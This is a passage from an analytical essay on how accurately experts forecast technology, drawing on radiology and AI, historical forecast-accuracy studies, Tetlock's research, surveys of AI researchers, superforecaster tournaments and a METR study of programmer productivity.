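But the law that requires a physician's reading does not set how long it must take. If software had been doing most of the work, each radiologist could have signed many more reports, and hospitals would have needed fewer radiologists. According to the post, limits on training places hold down the supply of radiologists, so a fall in demand would lower their pay rather than their numbers, and their pay has risen. Legal protection therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the growth in scans and the narrowness of the tools must account for much of the rest. A defender of the post could answer that a radiologist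 who is liable for a report has to look at the images properly, however good the software is, and this probably does limit the time saved.

In the Swedish trial, software cut the reading by almost half even though a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. So the law matters most at the last step, from a little human reading to none, and some European countries now permit that step for normal breast screens. Translators and illustrators have no such legal protection, because clients can switch to software once they judge it good enough. The example of radiologists, Gans's canary, is therefore reassuring only for people in licensed professions whose work consists of many different tasks.

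Herpfer draws a wider lesson from accountants, who moved to advisory work when spreadsheets took over their arithmetic. He says the lesson holds only as long as AI cannot do every task in a job. Langlotz and Erickson used similar historical comparisons, and all these comparisons involve machines that did one part of the work.

AI may also be harming radiologists' training, which employment figures don't measure. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, argue that AI may be removing the routine work on which beginners learn. The New Republic's resident made the same complaint about promises that AI would handle the easy scans, since they are easy only to someone who has read thousands of them. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, adds that nobody can safely delegate a task without knowing it well enough to notice the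 machine's mistakes. Hinton, Emanuel and the radiologists who answered them in 2017 debated whether radiologists would still have jobs and said little about how new ones would be trained.

### Forecasts still open

The radiologists' main forecasts are for 2037 to 2040, so a shortage in 2026 supports them but doesn't prove them right. Some of the optimists' forecasts can't be checked yet either.

| Forecast | Falls due | What would refute it |
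|---|---|---|
| Emanuel, 2017: radiologists out of a job | 2027 | Strong demand for radiologists at the end of 2027 |
| Erickson, 2017: software can report common CT, MRI and ultrasound scans | 2027 | No software able to write usable reports for them |
| Hinton, 2023: deep learning equals radiologists | 2033 to 2038 | Radiologists still clearly better in 2038 |
| Siegel, 2017: no replacement within twenty years | 2037 | Most scans read without a radiologist before then |
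| Chan and Siegel, 2019: obstacles preclude replacement | At least 2039 | The same |
| Brink and Hricak, 2023: radiologists who only read images may become obsolete | About 2040 | Nothing clear, because of "may" |

The last of these comes from inside the profession. James Brink held the post at Massachusetts General Hospital that James Thrall had held during the scare over India. In *Radiology 2040*, Brink and Hricak (2023) warned that radiologists who only interpreted images would become a commodity, and perhaps obsolete. They thought the greatest risk was that the doctors who order scans would use AI to read the images themselves (Massachusetts General Hospital, *Radiology 2040*). PACS had already let those doctors see the images without visiting a radiologist. Neither Hinton nor Emanuel had described this possibility, which would not require changing the rule that a licensed physician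 must read the scan, since the ordering doctor is one.

Several professional bodies have predicted, without giving a date, that AI will not replace radiologists. In 2019 the European Society of Radiology asked in *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence* whether it would, and answered "NO". The title of *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021* includes the claim that a more visible radiologist "can never be replaced by AI". One narrower claim has already failed. In 2017 Adam Flanders, who chaired the Radiological Society of North America's informatics committee, said that AI tools "certainly can't operate unsupervised". In 2026 European regulators certified an AI tool to do so, though only for breast screens that it judges normal.

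## Do experts err in one direction, and does eminence help?

Everyone who predicted in the 1980s when X-ray film would go out of use chose too early a date, while the speech researchers surveyed in 2009 expected most events to happen later than they did. Cases like these can't show which error is more common, partly because people tend to remember the forecasts that went badly wrong. Several researchers have instead collected hundreds of forecasts and checked them all.

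### Forecasts by the hundred

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) examined 1,556 predictions made by Americans in that period (the count is from Armstrong's 1980 paper, *The Seer-Sucker Theory*). Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Radiology fits that pattern, since several insiders predicted digital archives but hardly any predicted that the archives would empty the reading room.

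In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade each item on a five-point scale. About 45% of the items had an average grade of at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized", according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The panel gave high marks to pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts, and the lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, graded the list independently and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close.

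Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous, but they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, implies a probability of 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the hundred "very likely" innovations a higher probability than that, so they were badly overconfident.

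The best-known statistical study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), began as a project for the US Department of Defense. It tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking had a significant influence on accuracy. The project checked 310 forecasts, and an extension in 2012 checked 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Fye's team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, which is three years either way for a ten-year forecast. About 38 to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

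Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, later applied the same rule to 435 long-range forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The forecasts came from reports published between 1964 and 2000 on technology, population, energy and other subjects, and about 35% succeeded. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as those for ten, but the rule helped the longer forecasts by allowing larger errors, such as nine years either way on a thirty-year forecast.

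Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much higher score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about 2020 from five writers of the 1990s, one of whom had written a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 for entirely wrong to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76.

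Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Suppose someone in 1990 forecast a weapon for 2020 and a working version appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye's team would count it as a failure because 2005 falls outside the 2011–2029 window. If the weapon had appeared in 2022, only Fye's team would count the forecast as correct. Kott and Perconti also accepted a tested prototype anywhere in the world as success, and their judges were Army technologists assessing their own field.

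| Study | Forecasts | Test | Success | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1,556 American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half | No overall direction reported |
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Average grade from eight judges | About 45% | Mostly expected too much |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | As often late as early |
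| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts on six subjects | The same | 35% | As often late as early, among events that happened |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies forecast for 2020 | Ready by 2020, graded by ten judges | 76% | Scoring catches mainly over-optimism |

Albright, Fye's team, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information technology did better than others. Albright reports that Kahn and Wiener were right on about 80% of their forecasts in computers and communication and on no more than half in any other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, Army judges gave an average score of 0.87 to forecasts about sensing, processing and sharing information, and 0.65 to those about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright's explanation is that computing already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

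### Too early, too late or never

Fye's and Mullins's teams both concluded that forecasters are as likely to be late as early, but date errors can be measured only for events that happened. Mullins set aside 12 outliers and could date the outcome of 236 of the remaining 423 forecasts. Of those 236, 152 were successes and 84 missed on the date. As far as Mullins could establish, the other 187 had not come true. That is more than twice the number that missed on the date, so forecasters had a strong tendency to expect changes that never came, even though their date errors were balanced. Fewer than a third of the forecasts were about technology, so the proportions may differ for technology forecasts.

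The forecasts that Mullins classed as expert opinion came almost entirely from a 1964 study by the RAND research institute. Only 10 of the 61 succeeded. After the outliers were removed, 19 of 58 predicted events had happened, and these came on average six years sooner than the experts had said, so the experts erred in both directions. Some of the forecasts were also hard to score because of their wording. For example, the experts forecast a light rocket weapon for infantry by 1984, though soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

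These results weaken a popular conclusion from earlier work by Fye's team, that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. Experts may still be good at predicting whether something will happen within a few years, but one panel from 1964 isn't enough to settle that either.

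Forecasters overestimate most technologies but underestimate the few that take off. The economist John Kay also saw this pattern in Kahn and Wiener's list. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he wrote that projecting the pace of the 1960s forward would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile phones as another technology that was underestimated, and their success surprised even some of their promoters. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that in American manufacturing, the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of forecasts, while the internet of the 1990s greatly exceeded them.

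Amara's law is the claim by Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future in California, that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If that is true, short-range forecasts should tend to be too early and long-range ones too late. The 1997 speech survey fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence that long-range forecasts run late. The events that researchers expected within ten years came at least seven years late, while the median forecast for a machine that could pass as a person on the phone was 2050, which now seems far too late. But a forecast for 2050 could be settled by now only if the event came early, so the pattern would appear even if long-range forecasts had no bias.

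Mullins's forecasts avoid most of that problem because nearly all their predicted dates had passed. Mullins plotted date errors against forecast length and found no trend, except a slight one in the opposite direction to Amara's law that came from outliers. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, so this tests only the long-run half of the law. The film forecasts also count against that half, since the Arizona group looked twenty years ahead and was still too early. People quote Amara's law about technologies that eventually succeeded, such as the internet, and not about ones like human hibernation.

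### Do better-known experts forecast better?

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, reviewed the evidence on expertise in 1980 and argued that more expertise does not improve forecasts of change beyond a low level that people can reach quickly, so clients should hire the cheapest expert. His "seer-sucker theory" is that people will keep paying for seers no matter how much evidence there is that seers do not exist. His examples included 90 stock market forecasts by an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, of which 45 were right. He also cited a study in which 12 health professionals predicted how long 379 mental patients would stay in hospital, and the more experienced professionals were no more accurate.

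Some of this evidence has little bearing on technology, because share prices already reflect much of what experts know. An expert could understand an industry thoroughly and still fail to beat the market. Wise's sample is much more relevant, and it partly supports Armstrong. Wise found that accuracy was weakly related, at best, to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Armstrong, describing the same study, thought that people with relevant experience had done slightly better. He also acknowledged that his theory might not hold in every area.

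The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest test, which he described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Marquette University Law School, he followed 284 experts and some 82,000 predictions over about two decades. Experts divided their confidence among three possible outcomes for each question, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Tetlock scored their calibration and their discrimination, meaning how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't. According to Collins's summary of the results, the experts beat undergraduates but barely beat someone who gave each outcome one chance in three. Neither years of experience nor working within one's own specialty made much difference.

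Better-known experts made worse forecasts, which Tetlock blames on the demand for confident predictions. In *The problem with punditry*, he reports that optimists gave an average probability of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. He divides experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many small ones. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

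Tetlock measured prominence in the media, which differs from standing among scientists, and his questions concerned politics and economies. His result therefore doesn't show that a Nobel laureate will forecast badly. His distinction between foxes and hedgehogs applies better to experts predicting technology. Blinder and Emanuel each reasoned largely from one idea, while Levy, who was right about offshoring, combined several. When Luu reviewed the predictions of professional futurists, those who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally did poorly, even when the ideas were correct.

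The most direct test of scientific standing as a guide to accuracy comes from six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields to rate, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else present would do on questions about their subject. The specialists then estimated five to ten quantities that the organisers already knew, discussed their answers and estimated again. Their ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.85 overall), even where people had met only through a one-minute introduction.

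Those ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman's team correlated each person's standing with the size of their errors, so a negative correlation means that better-regarded people were more accurate. The six correlations ran from −0.39 to +0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to +0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. But each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest effect. Weighted by workshop size, the average correlation is about −0.18 in both rounds. Standing may therefore help a little, though a correlation of that size accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The questions were also about existing facts, where knowing the field ought to help more than it does in forecasting.

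*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result from a later exercise on the Great Barrier Reef, in which the accuracy of 76 participants did not clearly differ by title, employer or age. Participants who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than those who had not, which fits Armstrong's view that a little expertise helps but more adds nothing.

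Another well-known law, proposed by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, he is very probably wrong. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark fits this law. In Wise's sample, however, predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change, so denials as a group did not do worse. Age made no difference in the Great Barrier Reef study, although only six participants were over 60. Among speech researchers, years in the field made no difference to optimism.

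Clarke's law also has the advantage that later events can only support it, however good or bad the scientists' judgment was. Events can show that something is possible, but they can't show that it is impossible or will never happen, because it still might. A fairer test would require predictions with dates, and the hits would then be less impressive. Cold Takes puts the success rate of Clarke's own long-range predictions at about half.

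### Why a superb diagnostician may forecast badly

The psychologist James Shanteau argued that whether a profession develops reliable judgment depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well when they judge things rather than people's behaviour, when the same kind of problem comes up often, when conditions are stable, and when they soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters have most of these advantages, including daily feedback on their forecasts.

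Reading scans has many of these advantages too. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day for 220 working days a year sees 11,000 cases, and for some of them a biopsy, an operation or a later scan will show whether the reading was right. This feedback is plentiful but incomplete, which may be one reason Garland found his colleagues missing so much. Predicting adoption has almost none of these advantages. A radiologist might see three or four major technologies arrive in a career, each with different costs and rules, and adoption depends on how administrators, insurers and other doctors behave. The Arizona group made its forecast in 1982 and had to wait until 2002 to check its last predicted date.

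Skill at reading scans is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting who will read them in twenty years. Radiologists have relevant knowledge, such as what a department pays for and what it can't do without, and Thrall used it well. But a radiologist who has gained confidence from thousands of diagnoses can easily feel the same confidence about a forecast, without comparable practice at forecasting. Luu lists failing to seriously review past errors as another common trait of poor predictors. Shanteau's account explains why experts forecast adoption badly, but not why they so often predict too much adoption or expect it too soon.

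### What pulls forecasts off course

One possible cause of these errors is planning from the inside view, which means adding up the time needed for each step of one's own project. Lemke did this when he planned to build a PACS in five years with a fraction of the money it proved to need. The alternative is to look at how long similar projects took, known as a reference class. Ford's forecast of electronic health records used a curve that had described how other products spread, and it was among the closest in medicine. In Mullins's comparison, 48% of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, against 16% of those based on expert opinion, a gap too large to be chance. But the trend forecasts were mostly about urban populations and space technology, while the expert forecasts covered a wider range of subjects, so part of the gap may reflect easier questions.

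*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compares two statistical models that predicted advances in technical capabilities. One used four measures of how the frontier had moved before, and the other added twenty measures of the products on the market. Over 2,393 predictions for the years 2005 to 2023, the extra information made the ranking of likely advances worse in most years and made the higher probabilities overconfident. Models are not people, but the inside view would be expected to have a similar effect, with more detail making forecasters more confident but no more accurate. The inside view can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should make people's forecasts too early, and those of both the RAND panel and the speech researchers of 2009 were often too late.

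A forecaster's financial interest is a poor guide to whether the forecast is wrong. Wipro forecast 500 radiologists for a service it was selling, and Gates predicted a rush to voice search while running a company that sold the software. But Blinder, Wachter and Emanuel had nothing to sell and leaned the same way, while Hindel, whose employer marketed a PACS, was more cautious than the academics. The radiologists who denied that AI would replace them were defending their own jobs and have been right so far.

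Self-interest has a clearer effect on which forecasts people hear and act on. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that an expert who wants media attention should not be diffident. Armstrong describes six community hospitals in Michigan that commissioned forecasts of how many beds they would need. Where the forecasts differed from what the administrators already believed, the administrators used their own figures, which were higher at five of the six hospitals. The hospitals ended up with 50% too many beds. Armstrong advised clients to prefer experts who are not involved in the situation.

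Fear of discouraging funders affects what experts publish. The speech researchers kept their gloomy 1997 results out of print for eight years for this reason, and the closure of Bell Labs' programme after Pierce's letter shows that the fear was reasonable. Fye's team also found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others, though they were about as accurate, and vague wording is a safe choice for an agency with a budget to defend. But fear of losing funding doesn't by itself explain why the speech researchers' forecasts were wrong, because most of them answered anonymously in 1997 and still expected dictation, phone menus and voice control at home too early.

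The best-supported explanation is that experts base their forecasts of deployment on demonstrations. The Chicago group saw CAD help radiologists in a laboratory test with many cancers, but the benefit vanished in ordinary screening. Speech researchers did not foresee that websites would take over flight booking. Among the large studies, the forecasts that needed only a working system to come true scored highest. Kay gives the example of the automated grocery shop, which Kahn and Wiener's institute had expected. It was technically feasible by 1998, but customers did not want it.

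This also explains why forecasts about computing can look good in some of the large studies and poor in radiology. Steady trends in price and speed make it fairly easy to predict what a computer will be able to do, but those trends don't help predict whether Medicare will pay for it or whether a surgeon will give up film. Kott and Perconti left such matters out on purpose, since adoption mixes a technology's maturity with market conditions, and they recommend that others score forecasts by readiness too. That is sensible for an army planning its research, but a hospital choosing equipment or a student choosing a specialty needs to know whether the technology will be adopted.

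## How accurate have experts been about AI so far?

In surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, most of the predictions that can now be scored gave dates that were too late. In 2015, before these surveys, the usual worry was that AI researchers would expect too much too soon, like the radiologists who gave dates for the end of film. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that forecasts of human-level AI were probably too early by roughly decades, mainly because people who are hopeful about a technology are more likely to make a career of it, and hopeful forecasts are more likely to be published.

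### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and winning at the video game Angry Birds. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if none chose to. Respondents gave the number of years until they thought each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

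A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities checked the answers in February 2023 and judged, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, that ten of the 32 tasks had become feasible. The forecasts implied about nine. The surveyed experts had a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability that someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If all the experts' dates had been 1.5 times as far away, they would have scored 0.26, and if the dates had been closer by the same factor, 0.29. So their forecasts were not noticeably too early or too late overall.

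AI achieved ten of the 32 tasks, so someone who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). The researchers therefore estimated well how many tasks AI would achieve, but their knowledge of which ones improved their score almost not at all. They did have some idea of which ones, since randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. The scoring method also rounded their probabilities down, which probably made their score slightly worse.

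In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander first thought the accuracy of the 2016 survey "mind-boggling". He counted six tasks that came sooner than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. Then he looked at the 2022 survey, in which Grace's team asked the same questions in the same words of about 740 researchers, nearly all of them new respondents. By 2023, nine of the tasks had come sooner than the new median forecasts and none had come later.

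The second tally is partly a result of its timing. The earliest median forecast in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no task could have been late by 2023. Timing does not so easily explain other results. The researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. A program had already beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

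Alexander concluded that the first survey's forecasts had been lucky. He argued that people with no real model of when something will happen pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and that in 2016 those numbers happened to fit. The medians support him, since 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years ahead in 2016 and 16 were exactly five years ahead in 2022. The speech researchers, who kept forecasting "in 10 years", had the same habit. The AI researchers had noticed some of the progress, since their most common forecast fell from ten years to five, but the typical forecast date still moved three years later over those six years.

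The Rethink Priorities author drew a milder lesson, that the 2016 result should make sceptics trust the researchers slightly more, and pointed out that some of the 2022 medians had moved sensibly. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as meeting a milestone. Alexander thought ChatGPT had met the one for essays, but the other scorer disagreed, having found that teachers gave its history essays poor marks. Nobody had seriously tried to beat Angry Birds, so we can't tell whether a laboratory could have done so within a year. Even allowing for disputes over two or three tasks, the 2022 answers were poor. If the researchers had been skilled forecasters in 2016, the same kind of people answering the same questions should not have done so much worse six years later, so luck explains the 2016 result better than skill does.

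*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median the year before. A shift that large in one year suggests that AI progress surprised researchers. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, had also found that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

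The biggest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

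| Survey | Task | Median forecast | What happened | Date error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | By 2026 | −40 or lower |
| 2022 | The same | 2037 | By 2026 | −11 or lower |
| 2024 | Solve a problem like a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 | Solution published in 2026 | About −28 |

The journal milestone also required the machine to come up with the theorems, so a strict scorer might not count it as met in the first two rows. The third row is the most striking because the researchers gave that answer when the first strong reasoning models were already in use, less than two years before OpenAI published its solution.

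A panel of experts in 2025 did better, but its members disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

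### AI experts against superforecasters

If AI researchers are poor at predicting when AI will advance, people who are good at forecasting in general might do better. After his study of political experts, Philip Tetlock looked for people who consistently forecast well, and called the best of them superforecasters. Most earned the title in his geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and others joined later after doing well on a public forecasting site (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

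In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. It included short-term questions so that the organisers could later check who had been right. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those concerned AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

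| Outcome that AI reached | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four questions were not independent, though, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on all of them. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four.

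Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, because the experts did better on AI but worse on the other questions. Climate specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The specialists forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

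In both fields, the specialists expected more of their technology than the generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The questions also differed, since a benchmark score needs only a working model, while cheap hydrogen needs factories, customers and probably subsidies. Two climate questions are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit what happened in radiology, where insiders also predicted what the machine could do better than how much it would be used.

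Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, slightly beating the no-change method but not the trend method. The institute attributes these results partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't occur.

Some other groups have forecast AI well. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, examined an earlier AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that forecasters had not, overall, expected progress to be faster or slower than it was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked forecasts that people interested in AI had made around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the best end-of-year score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual figure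 was 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%, and their forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters followed AI closely enough to volunteer for the survey, so they were not a random sample of experts, which may be why they did so well.

### The 2026 panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026, including one to a question the panel had also answered nine months before. The question asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters'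 rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The panel forecast AI's "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of the longest software tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

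Progress was again faster than both groups expected. When the survey opened on 20 April, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The panel's most quoted forecast can't be scored for a long time. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The panel defined this as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

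This is a forecast of what other panellists will say, which isn't quite the same as a forecast of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel after critics showed that it had misdescribed a question of this type, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Todd's scoring of eighteen months

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous year and a half (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

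He included himself. In August 2025 he was more bullish than most of the panel, forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he put his forecasts about halfway between the slower and faster trends, but the faster one continued. He had also misread benchmark scores. Scores tend to rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, at least while they are low, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will therefore forecast too low.

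Todd's method has weaknesses, most of which bias it toward finding underestimates. Most of his examples are forecasts for the end of 2026, and he scored them in October, when a forecast could be shown to be too low but not too high. The panel's forecast for time horizons and the superforecasters' forecast for revenue already count as underestimates, while Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies, which he suspects is too high, is still open. But the misses in mathematics are too large for this to explain, and AI reached several of those milestones years earlier than forecast.

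Todd also had a position to defend, having argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. The panel's organisers wrote many of the questions he uses, so he couldn't tailor those, but he chose which to discuss. The questions he chose lean towards mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers and AI has improved fastest.

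His rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months actually happened in six to eighteen. An error of up to a year is small compared with the errors about film. In proportion to the forecast, though, something that takes eighteen months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted, and the Arizona radiologists were wrong by the same factor about when hospitals would begin to give up film.

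The results are similar for *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of researchers published in 2025 to show how quickly AI might take off. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project judged its own scenario broadly right about AI agents in 2025, including the tasks they did badly, but wrong to expect the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the lead was two months at most.

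Individual forecasters who know the field well can still underestimate AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports its author's earlier prediction that, during 2026, no AI connected to a video game like Pokémon only through general-purpose software would play it as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, a Claude model finished such a game in about 50 hours.

### Forecasting one's own work

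All these forecasts concern what a model can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, describes an experiment that tested what experts expected AI to do for people at work. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor and the Claude models of the time.

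Before the results came in, the programmers and outside experts in economics and in machine learning predicted how much AI would speed the programmers up. The table applies their predictions to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate after the experiment | 80 |
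| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the programmers 19% slower. The estimate is rough because there were so few of them, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone had predicted. The machine-learning experts knew the tools best, but their predictions were further off than those of the programmers, who were familiar with the work.

The programmers had every advantage that Shanteau thought experts need. They knew their own projects, did this kind of task all the time, and had each just finished about 15 such tasks. They still believed afterwards that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Feedback evidently has to be measured to be useful, since a programmer never sees how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. The doctors who liked their new AI scribes in uncontrolled studies were in the same position.

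The result applies to a narrow case. The programmers knew their code so well that AI could add little to what they knew, the projects had high standards for any change, and the AI tools were from early 2025. METR began a larger experiment later that year and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study were now about 18% faster with AI, while newly recruited ones were about 4% faster. Neither figure was clearly different from zero.

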